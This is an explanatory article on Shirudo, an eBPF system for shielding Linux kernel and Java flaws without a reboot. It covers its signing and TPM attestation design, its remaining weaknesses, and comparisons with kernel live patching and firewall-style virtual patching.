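The gate has to cover changes to eBPF maps as well as program loading, because eBPF programs keep some of their data in maps that other programs can change. Cloudflare's shield for CopyFail, for instance, had a list of programs that could still use the blocked operation. An intruder who could add a program to such a list could use that operation without forging or removing the shield.

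Shirudo also protects its files with a label named security.bpf.shirudo, stored as an extended attribute, a small piece of data attached to a file. The label is on the Shirudo program, everything in its data directory (including the upatches), and the links that keep active shields attached to their hooks. The BPF LSM program blocks unlabelled programs from using labelled objects and from adding or changing the label.

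A Linux file can have several names, and Shirudo's label applies to the file under all of them. A rule based on file names would be easier to evade, because an attacker could reach the file through a name that the rule didn't mention. The kernel can also attach the label to a new file before any other program can see it. Otherwise, an attacker could try to open the file before Shirudo labelled it.

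### The record in the TPM

The TPM contains registers that software can change only by extending them. To extend a register, the chip combines the old value with the hash of a new event and stores the hash of the result, so software can't set the register to a value of its choice. Shirudo extends a register when it starts, when it loads or unloads an upatch, and, according to Bisi, when the update list or the keys change. It also writes each event to an ordinary log.

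A simplified example shows how this works. Instead of a real hash, suppose the chip multiplies the old value by 7, adds the event's number and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0:

| Event | Number | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirudo starts | 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Shield A loads | 35 | 12 × 7 + 35 = 119 | 19 |
| Shield B loads | 48 | 19 × 7 + 48 = 181 | 81 |
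| Shield A unloads | 61 | 81 × 7 + 61 = 628 | 28 |

Suppose an intruder deletes the last line from the log to hide that shield A has gone. Repeating the calculation from the remaining three lines gives 81, but the chip holds 28. A false entry would also show up. If shield B had never loaded and the intruder had written it into the log, the calculation would give 81 while the chip still held 19. Swapping the order of the two shields would give 59 instead of 81.

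This arithmetic is so simple that the intruder could repair the first deception by adding an event with the number 85, since 28 × 7 + 85 = 281, which ends in 81. A real hash has so many possible values that nobody could find a suitable event by trial and error.

The operator also needs to know that the value came from the chip. In a procedure called remote attestation, the operator sends a new random number, and the TPM signs it together with the value, using a key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is new each time, an intruder can't reuse an old answer.

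Shirudo itself checks the record before changing anything. If the values don't match, it refuses the operation, loads nothing and treats the machine as tainted. An intruder might be able to exploit this caution. Root can normally extend a TPM register, so unless Shirudo also controls access to the chip, an intruder with root could add one meaningless event and stop the machine from accepting any more shields. The operator would at least see that the machine was tainted.

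The TPM also matters because root can often change the files that a machine boots from. An intruder could try to make the next boot skip Shirudo or leave the keyring open long enough to add a key. Secure Boot, which refuses to start software without a valid signature, makes this harder. But ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* describes 11 vulnerable boot loaders, all signed by Microsoft, that let attackers bypass Secure Boot.

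Measured boot lets the software start but records its hash in the TPM, so an unexpected boot loader changes the recorded value even if its signature is valid. Wisehart's *Remote Attestation* (2026) explains that the operator can then check a machine's firmware, kernel and initial files after each restart, and in some setups its main file system too. Someone still has to decide which values are correct and what to do with a machine that reports others. *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation service Keylime, warns that the security of such a service depends heavily on how the operator sets it up. If nobody checks the values, a machine that boots without Shirudo could go on handling customer data.

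### No daemon and no open port

A security program that runs permanently, called a daemon, is itself a target. An intruder with root access can try to stop it, and if it listens for commands on a network port, remote attackers can try to break in through that port. Because the daemon usually has extensive privileges, a flaw in it can leave the system less secure than it would be with no protection.

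Shirudo has no daemon or listening port. Its gate and shields are eBPF programs inside the kernel, so they keep working when no Shirudo process is running. The target makes all the connections itself to fetch packages and send data to the operator's monitoring system. Fastabend and his co-authors describe a new kernel feature that lets eBPF programs send network messages directly. Shirudo could use it to report regularly that it is still working, without depending on a process that root could stop.

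The disadvantage is that the operator can't push an urgent shield to a target, which finds it only the next time it checks the list. If targets check every ten minutes, a new shield reaches them after five minutes on average, still far quicker than a reboot cycle. Checking more often shortens the delay but puts more load on the registry.

### The step outside the signature

At the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026, Fastabend and his co-authors identified an important gap in this design. The signature doesn't cover attaching the shield to a hook or pinning it there. The signed loader only loads the shield into the kernel and gives an ordinary program outside the kernel a handle to it. That program then attaches the shield and pins it, which keeps the attachment in place after the program exits.

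A shield does nothing until it is attached. If an intruder could interfere with the ordinary program at the right moment, the kernel might load a genuine, validly signed shield that never blocked anything. The TPM record could still look normal if Shirudo records only that the shield loaded, and not whether it was attached.

The intruder could also attach some programs to the wrong hook. The kernel sets a BPF LSM program's hook when it loads the program, so the hook is hard to change later. But a kprobe program normally gets its hook only when it is attached, and a detector attached to the wrong function would never raise an alarm.

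The labels provide some protection, because an unlabelled program can't take over the attachment. But the program that attaches shields is an ordinary process, and root can influence ordinary processes in many ways, such as connecting a debugger or changing the libraries they use. The BPF LSM program would have to block each of these.

The developers want the signed loader to attach and pin the shield itself, and the kernel to handle removal in the same way. The loader also doesn't yet support every type of eBPF program. OpenNET mentions no change to any of this in its account of the November release. Given the time between kernel releases, a fix for a gap named in October was unlikely to be in a standard kernel by November. The developers could add a fix sooner to the modified kernel that Shirudo needs, but there is no public sign that they have.

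### What an attacker can still do

A stolen signing key would defeat most of these protections, since the kernel can't distinguish the thief's programs from the operator's. The thief would still have to get a program onto the targets, for example through the registry and the update list, or by already having root access to a machine. The program would then run inside the kernel as if the operator had approved it.

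An attacker may not need to steal the key. If the automatic process that builds and publishes each tagged version also signs it, anyone who can create a tag in the code repository can get a valid signature. Keeping the key in separate hardware and having a person approve each signature would be safer. An AI agent that writes shields does not need access to the key.

Replacing a stolen key could be difficult, because nobody, including the operator, can add a key to the keyring once it is sealed. The operator would have to reboot the targets, which Shirudo is meant to postpone. The keyring can hold several keys, so as a precaution the operator could add a spare at boot and store it offline. The gate can distinguish between keys, so the operator might be able to change its rules to reject the stolen one until the next reboot.

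None of these measures can stop an attacker who can write to kernel memory. The keyring, the gate and the shields are all in that memory, so the attacker could make the gate accept everything or disable a shield without using the bpf system call. Shirudo would record nothing in the TPM, because none of its code would have run, and the log and the register would still match. The record is good evidence of what Shirudo loaded, but it can't prove that a shield is still working.

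Many of the flaws that Shirudo is meant to cover give an attacker this kind of access. A shield that works against one flaw also protects the other shields from attacks through that flaw. But if the kernel has another serious flaw without a shield, an attacker can use it to remove every shield on the machine. Rebooting and checking the measured boot is the most reliable way to return to a known state.

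An intruder can also keep new shields from arriving without touching the existing ones. With root rights, they might block the connection to the registry or stop whatever triggers the regular check. Someone who controls the network could keep sending the same old list. Its number would match the target's own, so the check would find nothing new.

The operator can detect this from outside by comparing each target's number with the latest entry. A machine needs attention if it has stopped reporting, or if it has stayed at entry 2 for a day while the others are at 4. Large fleets always have some machines that are switched off or disconnected for harmless reasons, so the operator also needs a reliable inventory to distinguish those from machines that need attention.

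### Flaws in eBPF itself

Shirudo also depends on the security of eBPF. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used kernel fixes, syzbot reports and public CVE records to find where eBPF's vulnerabilities occur. It divided eBPF into the verifier, the compiler that turns bytecode into machine code, and the runtime, where programs execute and use maps and kernel functions. The runtime had the largest share of the flaws. Typically, two pieces of code interfered with each other, or the kernel kept using an object after releasing it.

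These proportions partly reflect where people have looked for flaws. Chen and colleagues also examined how Syzkaller, the testing tool behind syzbot, performed on Linux 5.10. It reached code in all three parts, but most of what it found fell within a small group of runtime flaws. The verifier may therefore have more undiscovered flaws than the records suggest.

Some known flaws in the verifier are serious. SecurityBrief UK reported that an earlier audit by the security company NCC Group found one that let a privileged attacker read and write any kernel memory. Developers have since fixed it. In September, Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) listed fixes for several more ways to get unsafe programs past the verifier. In one case, comparing two memory addresses could remove the verifier's note that one of them might be empty, so a program could use that address without a check.

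To exploit a verifier flaw, an attacker normally has to load a specially written program. Shirudo's gate blocks this unless the program has a valid signature, so a machine with Shirudo may be safer from these attacks than one where root can load any eBPF program. The gate would also block most eBPF rootkits.

The signature is less helpful against runtime flaws, because a legitimate shield can trigger them by accident. If the kernel mishandles a map when two processors change it at once, a legitimate shield that counts blocked requests might crash a busy server. An attacker might be able to cause the crash by sending many requests that the shield counts. The operator's tests might miss the problem if they send only a few requests at a time.

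Better testing tools could find some of these flaws earlier. *Adding KASAN support to eBPF* (Lothoré, 2026) describes work to extend the kernel's memory-error checker to eBPF programs. The checker reports when code reads or writes outside its memory or uses memory the kernel has already released. In its standard form it reserves an eighth of the machine's memory and slows the kernel noticeably, so operators would probably use it on test machines before signing a shield and leave it off in production.

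## How does Shirudo differ from kernel live patching?

Kernel live patching replaces a faulty function in the running kernel with a corrected one. A Shirudo shield for the kernel normally leaves the faulty function in place and blocks something an exploit needs to reach it. A live patch therefore disturbs less legitimate work, but someone must first work out how to correct the code. An operator can load a shield while kernel engineers are still preparing the live patch.

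### How a live patch takes effect

A live patch is a kernel module that contains new versions of the faulty functions. Developers usually copy each function from the kernel's source code, correct it and compile the result. The module also lists which old function each new one replaces.

The kernel redirects calls to the new function rather than writing it over the old one, which a processor may be executing at that moment. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* page, this relies on ftrace, a facility for tracing which functions the kernel runs. The compiler leaves a place at the start of most functions where ftrace can insert a call to its own code. When a live patch is active, that code sends each call to the new function before the old one has changed anything.

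The difficult part of live patching is deciding when to switch to the new code. A fix that only adds a length check can take effect at any time, because the function otherwise behaves as before. But some fixes change how functions work together. Suppose a function releases a lock when it finishes, and the fix makes its caller release it instead. A task that ran the old caller with the new function would never release the lock, and anything else that needed it would wait forever.

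To avoid such mixtures, the kernel switches each task (a thread of a program or of the kernel itself) separately. It checks the stack of a sleeping task, which shows the functions the task has started but not finished. If no affected function is on the stack, the task can safely switch to the new versions. Other tasks switch when they leave the kernel and return to their own code. Until a task switches, it keeps using the old functions, which contain the flaw.

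This usually takes a few seconds, but a task can delay it by sleeping inside an affected function, for example while waiting for data. Every 15 seconds, the kernel wakes the remaining tasks with a fake signal to get them to switch. An administrator can also force the change, but the Linux kernel documentation warns that this may harm the system and advises planning a reboot afterwards.

### From Ksplice to a common core

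Ksplice was the first widely used system of this kind for Linux. Jeff Arnold developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released it in 2008. Ksplice compares kernels compiled with and without a fix to find the functions that differ. It originally stopped the whole machine briefly and replaced all those functions at once, provided no task was in the middle of one. Oracle bought the company behind Ksplice in 2011 and still offers it to its Linux customers.

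In 2014 Red Hat introduced kpatch and SUSE introduced kGraft. Early versions of kpatch stopped the machine to check every task's stack, while kGraft let each task switch to the patched code as it left the kernel. Developers from both companies then built a common core, which became part of Linux 4.0 in 2015. Since Linux 4.12, released in 2017, that core has combined kGraft's task-by-task switching with kpatch's stack checks.

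### What live patching cannot fix

A live patch normally starts from a finished fix. At Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, the live patching team works from patches the kernel team has already written, according to the company's *Patch lifecycle*. Turning one of these into a live patch can be much harder than writing an ordinary patch.

Changes to data structures are a common reason. For example, a fix might add a field to the structure that describes a network connection. Connections opened before the patch would lack this field, so a new function that looked for it would read whatever came next in memory. Developers can sometimes store the extra value elsewhere, but they still have to decide what it should be for each existing connection. Patel (2025) writes in Canonical's *Mythbusting the scope of Livepatch protection* that some fixes need a reboot because they restructure too much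 code or change the kernel's binary interface, on which separately compiled software depends.

Live patching also can't change the functions that implement ftrace, because redirecting a call to one would trigger another redirection, and so on without end. Inlined functions are less of a problem for live patching than for eBPF, because developers can replace every function that contains a copy.

Each live patch is also made for a particular kernel build. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:62639* contains one package for build 427.100.1 of kernel 5.14.0 and another for build 427.113.1. Canonical's Livepatch Service covers only kernels that Canonical released (*What kinds of updates will be provided by the Ubuntu Livepatch Service?*). A company that builds its own kernels, such as Cloudflare, would have to make its own live patches.

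Kernel live patching doesn't fix flaws outside the kernel. Patel notes that Canonical's service doesn't cover software libraries such as OpenSSL. Kernel live patching couldn't have fixed Java4Shell either, because that flaw was in Java.

### What the distributions cover in 2026

None of the main providers tries to live patch every vulnerability. Red Hat covers selected CVEs that it rates Important or Critical. Canonical covers CVEs that it rates high or critical, if it can patch them safely in memory. Patel argues that live patching 90–95% of vulnerabilities would be impractical and could make machines hang.

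The live patch updates therefore cover few flaws. The Red Hat advisory mentioned above lists five CVEs, and Oracle's *New Ksplice updates for RHCK 9 (ELSA-2026-36018)* lists eight. Both include CVE-2026-43112, an out-of-bounds read in the kernel's file-sharing code. The kernel team now assigns more than eight CVEs a day. SUSE no longer fixes every kernel CVE even in its ordinary updates. Most kernel CVEs don't matter on a typical server, but an operator can't assume that a particular flaw will get a live patch.

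Coverage also depends on the processor. Red Hat makes live patches only for x86-64 and IBM's POWER processors. SUSE also makes them for IBM mainframes. Canonical's *Kernels covered by Livepatch* shows that its service reached ARM64 only with Ubuntu 26.04. Shirudo supports ARM64 and RISC-V, so it could help on some machines where no distribution offers live patches, but it doesn't support POWER or mainframes.

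None of these services lets an operator avoid reboots forever. Red Hat normally makes live patches for a kernel for six months after releasing it, so customers have to install a newer kernel and reboot at least twice a year. Some customers can pay for longer support. Canonical's limit is 9 or 13 months, depending on the kernel. Oracle offers Ksplice to customers with Premier Support and can install the updates automatically, according to *New Ksplice updates for RHCK 9 (ELSA-2026-30848)*.

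CopyFail is one example of how long a live patch can take. Romer (2026), in *[LSN-0120-1] Linux kernel vulnerability*, announced Canonical's live patch for CopyFail on 1 June, 33 days after the disclosure. Oracle had released a corrected kernel by 4 May, according to LinuxSecurity's *Oracle Linux 8 ELSA-2026-50255 Kernel Important Copy Fail* (2026), and Oracle's *ELSA-2026-50255 can now be patched using Ksplice* reports that the same fix can be applied without a reboot.

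Cloudflare's eBPF shield took far less time, but the company was protecting only its own servers and already had the tools. Canonical had to support four Ubuntu releases, each with several kernel variants. Canonical also had a quicker remedy for most users. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026), dated one day after the disclosure, describes an update that disabled the faulty module. SUSE recommended blocking the module while it prepared new kernels.

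Canonical would like to release each live patch together with the corrected kernel, but its *When should I expect updates?* says a live patch can take longer to develop and test.

### The two methods on one bug

Consider again a kernel function that copies a message into a 64-byte space without checking the message's length. The corrected version needs one extra test:

```
handle_message(message):

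    if message.length > 64:
        return "invalid message"

    copy message into the 64-byte space
```

A live patch installs this version. Messages of up to 64 bytes then work as before, and longer ones produce an error no matter how they reach the function.

A shield can do the same only if eBPF is allowed to override this function's result and can read the length when the function starts. Otherwise, the shield has to block the socket that carries the messages, which stops short messages too.

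| | Live patch | eBPF shield |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The function gains the missing check | The kernel refuses an operation, and the faulty function stays in memory |
| What the author must know | The correct code and the exact kernel build | A step that every version of the exploit needs, and sometimes the exact build |
| Who usually writes it | The distribution's kernel engineers | The operator's engineers or an AI agent |
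| Likely cost of a mistake | A crash or damaged data | Blocked legitimate work, or an attack that gets through |
| How to remove it | Disable it if the distribution supports this, otherwise reboot | Add a delete entry to the update list |

An AI agent could write this live patch too. The correction is short, and existing tools can build the module. But the module runs with the kernel's full privileges, and no verifier checks it first. If the real function held a lock and the agent's new check returned without releasing it, one long message could freeze part of the system. The eBPF verifier rules out many such mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer eBPF for code written in a hurry. It doesn't guarantee safety, though, since Yang found a crash in a program it had accepted.

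Distributions compensate with testing. Canonical first loads a live patch on the kernel it was written for and runs the kernel's regression tests. It then releases the patch in stages, for example to 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the machines on its free tier, before paying customers receive it. Each machine reports on its health 1, 5 and 15 minutes after the patch takes effect, and Canonical can stop distributing a patch that causes problems. An operator who writes a shield for a few dozen servers has no such group of earlier users.

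Live patches can carry over mistakes from the original fix, and they leave similar flaws elsewhere untouched. For example, Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:24814* contains a live patch for Fragnesia, a variant of Dirty Frag with its own CVE. A broad shield can sometimes stop such variants too.

Removing a bad live patch can require a reboot, the interruption that the patch was supposed to prevent. The kernel lets an administrator disable a live patch by writing a zero to a control file, and tasks then gradually return to the old functions. But Red Hat doesn't support unloading a live patch from a running kernel, so its customers have to uninstall the package and reboot. Patel also considers a reboot the safest way to revert. Deleting a shield needs no reboot, though it reopens the flaw.

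Canonical's June live patch update fixed CVE-2026-23112, a missing length check in the code that lets other machines use a server's disks over the network. A message with an excessive length or offset could make the kernel go past the end of a list. The live patch added the check and left the disks available. A shield would probably have been a poor substitute, because there seems to be no security checkpoint between the message's arrival and the faulty code. The operator could have blocked all connections to the disk service, but the other machines would have lost access to the disks.

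### Can Shirudo replace kernel code?

The title of the developers' conference talk calls Shirudo "BPF live-patching infra", and Isovalent writes that a mitigation can "replace the vulnerable code with fixed code". This is a fair description for Java, where an upatch can change an application's bytecode, but it is true of the kernel only in a few places.

Some kernel functions make a decision, such as whether a requested setting is valid, without changing much else. If eBPF is allowed to override the result, a program can skip the function and return a better answer. But most kernel functions do their work by changing kernel memory, which an eBPF program can't freely do.

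Kernel developers have also made some parts of the kernel replaceable through a feature called struct_ops. For example, an eBPF program can provide the algorithm that decides how fast to send data over a TCP connection. If the standard algorithm had a flaw, an operator could switch new connections to a corrected version written in eBPF. This is close to live patching, but it works only for parts that developers made replaceable in advance. In October, Fastabend and his co-authors still listed struct_ops among the program types that Shirudo's signed loader needed to support.

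Borkmann and Fastabend's plan to open more functions to fmod_ret wouldn't let eBPF rewrite those functions. Their conference abstract uses the phrase "on-the-fly live mitigations", which fits better than "live patching". If an operator's records mark a shielded flaw as "patched", someone might cancel the reboot or remove the shield while the faulty code is still running.

### Moving from a shield to a live patch

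If a distribution has already released a tested live patch for the operator's kernel, that patch is usually a better choice than a shield. A shield is more useful while the patch is still being prepared, or when nobody will make one, as may happen if the operator builds its own kernel. A shield also makes sense if it can block a feature that the machine doesn't use. If fixing the flaw requires a major redesign and the machine needs the affected feature, the operator may have to reboot.

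Suppose the flaw with the 64-byte messages becomes public on a Monday, with an exploit, and the live patch arrives two weeks later. On Tuesday the operator loads a shield that blocks the sockets, which disables one internal service. When the live patch is ready, the operator loads it alongside the shield and waits until every task has switched to the patched code. For each live patch, the kernel provides a file that contains 1 during the switch and 0 afterwards. The operator then removes the shield, which restores the internal service, and can install the corrected kernel at the next planned reboot.

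The operator should run the reproducer on a test machine that has the live patch but no shield. If both are active, the shield may stop the attack before it reaches the corrected function, and the operator would not learn whether the live patch works.

A live patch is a kernel module, so the machine has to accept modules from the distribution. To keep an intruder from loading a module too, the operator should make sure the kernel refuses modules without a trusted signature.

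Detectors need more care than shields placed at security checkpoints, because a detector may be attached to the faulty function itself. Once the kernel redirects calls to a corrected function, it ignores kprobes inside the old one. A detector there would stop reporting attacks, and an operator might think the attacks had ended. A kretprobe, which runs when a function returns, can conflict with the live patch because both need to control where the function returns to. The kernel accepts whichever was installed first and rejects the other.

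Red Hat's *Applying patches with kernel live patching* is stricter and forbids using kprobes during or after loading a live patch. The patch might not take effect until administrators remove the probes. An operator on Red Hat would have to remove any kprobe detectors before installing the live patch. A BPF LSM shield can stay in place in the meantime, because it attaches to a security checkpoint and doesn't use a kprobe.

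## How does Shirudo differ from virtual patching?

Virtual patching usually means blocking attacks on a known flaw with a filter, such as a firewall, in front of the vulnerable software. A Shirudo shield has the same purpose but works inside the machine, where it can respond to what a program is doing as well as to the data the program receives. This lets it stop attacks that never pass through a firewall. But every protected machine needs its own copy, and a mistake in the shield can disrupt the whole machine.

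### How a firewall rule blocks a known attack

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, defines a virtual patch in its *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* as a "security policy enforcement layer" that prevents and reports attempts to exploit a known vulnerability. A virtual patch doesn't change the application's code. The term was coined by the makers of intrusion prevention systems, which inspect network traffic and drop anything that matches a known attack. According to OWASP's *Virtual Patching Best Practices*, people now use it mostly for web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites.

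The cheat sheet's example is a shopping cart add-on for the website software WordPress. One page takes a number called reqID from the web address and puts it into a database command without checking it. An attacker can send `1' or 1='1` instead of a number, and the database treats the extra text as part of the command.

The quickest remedy is a rule that refuses any reqID containing a single quotation mark. This stops the published attack, but an attacker may find a version that doesn't need the mark. A better rule describes what a valid request looks like and refuses everything else:

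```
decode the web address

if the request is for the vulnerable page:

    if there is not exactly one value called reqID:
        refuse

    if reqID contains anything except the digits 0 to 9:
        refuse
```

No database command consists only of digits, so this rule also stops attacks nobody has thought of yet. The first test matters because an attacker might send two values, a harmless one for the firewall to check and a malicious one for the application to use.

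OWASP argues that halving the exposure in 10 minutes is better than removing it in 48 hours. It recommends approving virtual patches as quickly as antivirus updates, because they don't change the application's code and need less testing. That advice is riskier for a kernel shield, because a mistake could prevent every program on the machine from opening a certain type of socket, whereas a bad rule for reqID breaks one web page.

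### Attacks that a firewall rule misses

A firewall has to interpret a request the same way as the application behind it. In a web address, for example, `%27` stands for a single quotation mark. If the application decodes the address twice and the firewall only once, an attacker can encode the mark twice and get it past the rule. An attacker may also be able to split a message across several packets so that no single packet matches the rule.

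Encryption is a bigger obstacle. Companies often give a web firewall the keys to their website's encrypted traffic, but this is harder if an application uses its own form of encryption. *Vulnerability-Specific Execution Filtering for Exploit Prevention on Commodity Software* (Newsome, Brumley and Song, 2006) calls supplying the key to a filter "awkward and application-specific".

Even readable input may not contain enough information to identify an attack. The malformed text that triggers Java4Shell is never valid Base64, but a firewall cannot determine which parts of a request Elasticsearch will decode, and a rule that checked every part would block a lot of ordinary text. Other flaws depend on what is in the program's memory. For example, a message that refers to a file may be harmless while the file is open but dangerous just after the program has released the memory that described the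 file.

Local attacks don't have to pass through a firewall. An attacker who uses CopyFail already has an ordinary account on the machine, or control of a program there. The attack consists of system calls, which go directly from a program to the kernel. A firewall might have stopped the attacker from getting in, but it never receives these system calls, so it can't block them. For flaws of this kind, a firewall rule can't replace a shield in the kernel.

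### Microsoft's Shield filters

Researchers at Microsoft moved the filter onto the vulnerable machine more than 20 years ago. In *Shield*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2004) sought a defence against worms, programs that spread by themselves from one vulnerable machine to the next. Patches for the flaws that worms exploited had often been available for a long time, but administrators were reluctant to install them, with some reason. Microsoft published 49 security bulletins in 2003 and later had to update the patches for ten of them, eight because of side effects.

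The filters, which Wang and colleagues also called shields, sat between the machine's network software and the application. They were "vulnerability-specific, exploit-generic", meaning that each described the conditions under which a particular flaw could do harm, whatever the attack looked like.

The Slammer worm, which spread in 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, shows the difference. The software copied a message into a space that was too small. A filter for the exploit would look for the worm's code, and an attacker could evade it by rewriting that code. Every attack on the flaw had to send a message too long for the space, so the Shield filter dropped any such message to the relevant port.

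For some flaws, a message is dangerous only at a certain point in an exchange between two machines. Shield tracked the exchange and checked the messages that arrived at that point. Much as with Shirudo, an operator could add a filter without restarting anything and remove it after installing the real patch.

The tests were small but encouraging. The Slammer filter didn't wrongly block any of the 36 requests in a test suite from the database's maker. On a fast network, intercepting the traffic reduced a server's throughput by 12%, and checking it by another 11%. Wang and colleagues thought that a version inside the kernel could avoid much of this slowdown.

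The analysis of the 2003 bulletins also shows the limits of network filters. Twelve bulletins described memory flaws in servers that a worm might exploit, and all twelve were easy to filter. Another 24 described flaws that needed a user to do something, such as visit a malicious website, and these were usually hard to filter. Six described purely local flaws, which Shield could not filter at all.

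Newsome and colleagues then moved the check into the vulnerable program. Their system starts with a recording of a successful attack and works backwards from the instruction that misused the attacker's data to the one that first read it. It adds checks only to the instructions on this path, eight in one example, and stops the program if untrusted data reaches the end of the path again. Following untrusted data through an entire program can make it 30 times slower, but following it along one path usually slows it by a few percent. Encrypting or re-encoding the attack doesn't help the attacker, because the program has decoded the data by the time the last check runs.

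Shirudo applies the same principle. Cloudflare's shield for CopyFail, which Shirudo's developers use as a model, blocks a step that every version of the exploit needs. A detector placed next to a faulty write is even closer to the work of Newsome and colleagues, since it checks the values the kernel is about to use.

A shield follows the principle only if its author writes it that way. OWASP warns against rules that block only the exact text in a tester's report, and an AI agent could similarly write a shield that blocks only the reproducer.

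Unlike Shirudo's developers, Microsoft's researchers designed a small policy language for writing filters, because they considered it safer than a general-purpose one. It was expressive enough for all the flaws they tried, but those were mostly simple errors in checking input, so this doesn't settle whether a policy language would be enough for the kernel.

### Log4Shell and Amazon's hot patch

In December 2021, defenders tried both firewall rules and emergency changes to running software against Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. Many Java applications use this library to write their logs. If logged text contained an expression beginning with `${jndi:`, Log4j could contact a server named in the text and run code from it. An attacker only had to get the text into a log, for example by sending it as the browser name in a web request.

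Firewall operators quickly added rules that blocked requests containing `${jndi:`. But Log4j also evaluated expressions inside other expressions, so an attacker could write `${${lower:j}ndi:`, where the inner expression produces the letter j. Log4j then assembled the blocked text after the request had passed the firewall.

Firewall makers extended their rules, and attackers found more spellings. A rule that describes valid input, like the one for reqID, would have been hard to write because a log can contain almost any text. Some text also reached Log4j from files or other internal systems without passing through a firewall. The rules still stopped many simple attacks while people installed the fix.

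Amazon released a hot patch, a change to software that is already running. It used a Java agent to replace the method that carried out these lookups with one that always returned the same text. The spelling of the attack no longer mattered, because every version of the attack had to use this method. Shirudo's Java upatches are based on the same technique.

Amazon also provided a service to protect every Java application on a machine by repeatedly looking for new Java processes and patching them. In April 2022 the security company Palo Alto Networks revealed that this service had serious flaws. Before patching a process, the service ran that process's `java` program to check its version. If the process was in a container, the service ran the program with elevated privileges and without the container's usual restrictions.

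An attacker who controlled a container could therefore put a malicious program called `java` there and wait for the service to run it. This could give the attacker control of the whole machine, even if nothing on it used Log4j. Amazon released fixed versions that month.

The flaws were in the privileged software that found the processes and delivered the patch, not in the replacement method. This software deserves at least as much testing as the patches, because it often stays on the machine long after the emergency. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *VulShield* that poorly designed hot patches can create new security problems, such as unintended permissions.

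If Java applications load upatches themselves, as Bisi reports, Shirudo avoids part of this danger because no privileged process has to run programs found in containers.

A bigger concern is the privileged program that attaches Shirudo's eBPF shields to their hooks, because the operator's signature doesn't cover what that program does. Independent testers should examine it first, since the serious flaws in Amazon's hot patch were in a similar place.

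### Earlier eBPF systems

Researchers used eBPF to neutralise known flaws several years before Shirudo. *RapidPatch* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for small embedded devices, such as industrial controllers and medical equipment. These devices run simple real-time operating systems instead of Linux, and even a short pause can make them miss a deadline. The manufacturer builds a small eBPF runtime into the device's software in advance. Developers can then write one patch, based on the official fix, and use it on devices with different processors.

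RapidPatch has two kinds of patch. A filter patch only reads memory and determines whether the vulnerable function may continue. A code-replacing patch can also change memory or call other functions, so it can do the function's work correctly. One of the two worked for more than 90% of the flaws that He and colleagues examined. A patch delayed the device by less than 8 microseconds on average, and requests took less than 0.6% longer. Most of the remaining flaws involved fixes that changed too many functions, or code that the compiler had copied into other functions.

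In their conference slides, He and colleagues propose skipping the tests for filter patches, which were enough for 56% of the flaws. The runtime prevents these patches from writing to memory or running forever, so they can't corrupt the device. But a filter patch with the wrong limit could still reject a valid command to a motor. The slides leave patches with logical mistakes to future work, which is a good reason to keep testing filter patches.

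A later system, *AutoPatch* (2024), generates such patches automatically. It fixed more than 90% of 62 flaws on four devices. Like RapidPatch, it is closer to live patching than to virtual patching because it can correct the faulty function.

*PET* (Wang, Chen and Zeng, 2023) is more similar to a Shirudo shield. It is designed to protect the Linux kernel before a fix exists. It starts with a report from a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors in a test version of the kernel and records the faulty instruction. PET then finds the same instruction in the ordinary kernel and attaches an eBPF program just before it.

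In one PET example, a kernel function writes a byte past the end of a block of memory. Each time the kernel reaches the write instruction, PET's program checks whether the address falls between the start and end of the block. If it does, the kernel continues normally. Otherwise, the program records the attempt, arranges for the kernel to kill the process, and jumps to the end of the function, which returns an error. Other eBPF programs release any locks or memory that the function had taken.

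PET can skip the faulty instruction only because its developers added 639 lines of code to the kernel, including functions that let an eBPF program change the processor's registers, release locks and free memory.

PET blocked 31 of the 34 flaws in its test set. The other three had no test program to trigger them. Preparing the protection took less than five minutes for each flaw. PET's result isn't directly comparable with the 30 mitigations that Shirudo's developers had verified by October, but its ability to act at the faulty instruction is probably a large part of the difference.

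PET slowed the kernel by less than 3% on average for every flaw except one, which was in a function that handles incoming network packets. Because the check for that flaw ran on every packet, it slowed the kernel by 4.3% on average and by more than 10% in several network tests. With protection for all 34 flaws loaded, most tests ran about 10% slower. An operator who kept adding shields without removing old ones might see a similar slowdown.

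The added functions also make eBPF more dangerous, because a program that can change where the kernel continues executing could crash it or skip a security check. Wang, Chen and Zeng assume that any eBPF program of theirs that passes the verifier has no bugs, but the verifier has accepted many faulty programs. Recovery is also imperfect, because a person has to specify which operations PET must undo. The researchers' test machine remained stable during more than three months of use after repeated attacks, but they still recommend replacing PET's protection with the official patch as soon as possible.

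Li and colleagues point out another weakness in PET. One Linux flaw involved three faulty writes in a row, and a sanitizer report might mention only one of them. PET would then probably guard that write and leave the other two unprotected.

Li and colleagues' system, VulShield, uses a kernel module instead of eBPF, so it also works on older kernels, but no verifier checks the module. It can protect ordinary programs as well as the kernel. In a test on 32 flaws, it blocked nearly all of them completely and slowed the machine by at most about 1%. They also examined the official patches for 1,458 flaws and judged that VulShield could express 57% of them. Simple conditions may therefore be enough for more than half of all flaws, if the system can check those conditions at the right point in the code.

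### A virtual patch inside the host

A kernel shield that blocks attacks fits OWASP's definition of a virtual patch because it stops attackers from exploiting a known flaw without changing the faulty code. "Virtual patch inside the host" is therefore a good description of it.

Shirudo can load more than virtual patches. A detector only reports attacks, so it isn't a patch. A Java upatch that replaces a faulty method is a hot patch. The Java4Shell shield resembles both a virtual patch and a hot patch, since it changed the application but only to add a check.

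Bisi compares Shirudo to a web application firewall for the kernel, but cautions that it doesn't filter web requests at the edge of a network. A firewall usually runs on a separate machine, so an attacker who takes over the server can't switch it off from there, whereas a shield runs in the same kernel as the flaws it protects against. One firewall rule can also protect hundreds of servers, including those that nobody has prepared for Shirudo.

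For a flaw that attackers can reach over the network, an operator could use both, with a firewall rule to stop the simple attacks and a shield to catch those that get through. The table compares them with the two methods that correct the code:

| | Firewall rule | Shirudo kernel shield | Kernel live patch | Full patch |
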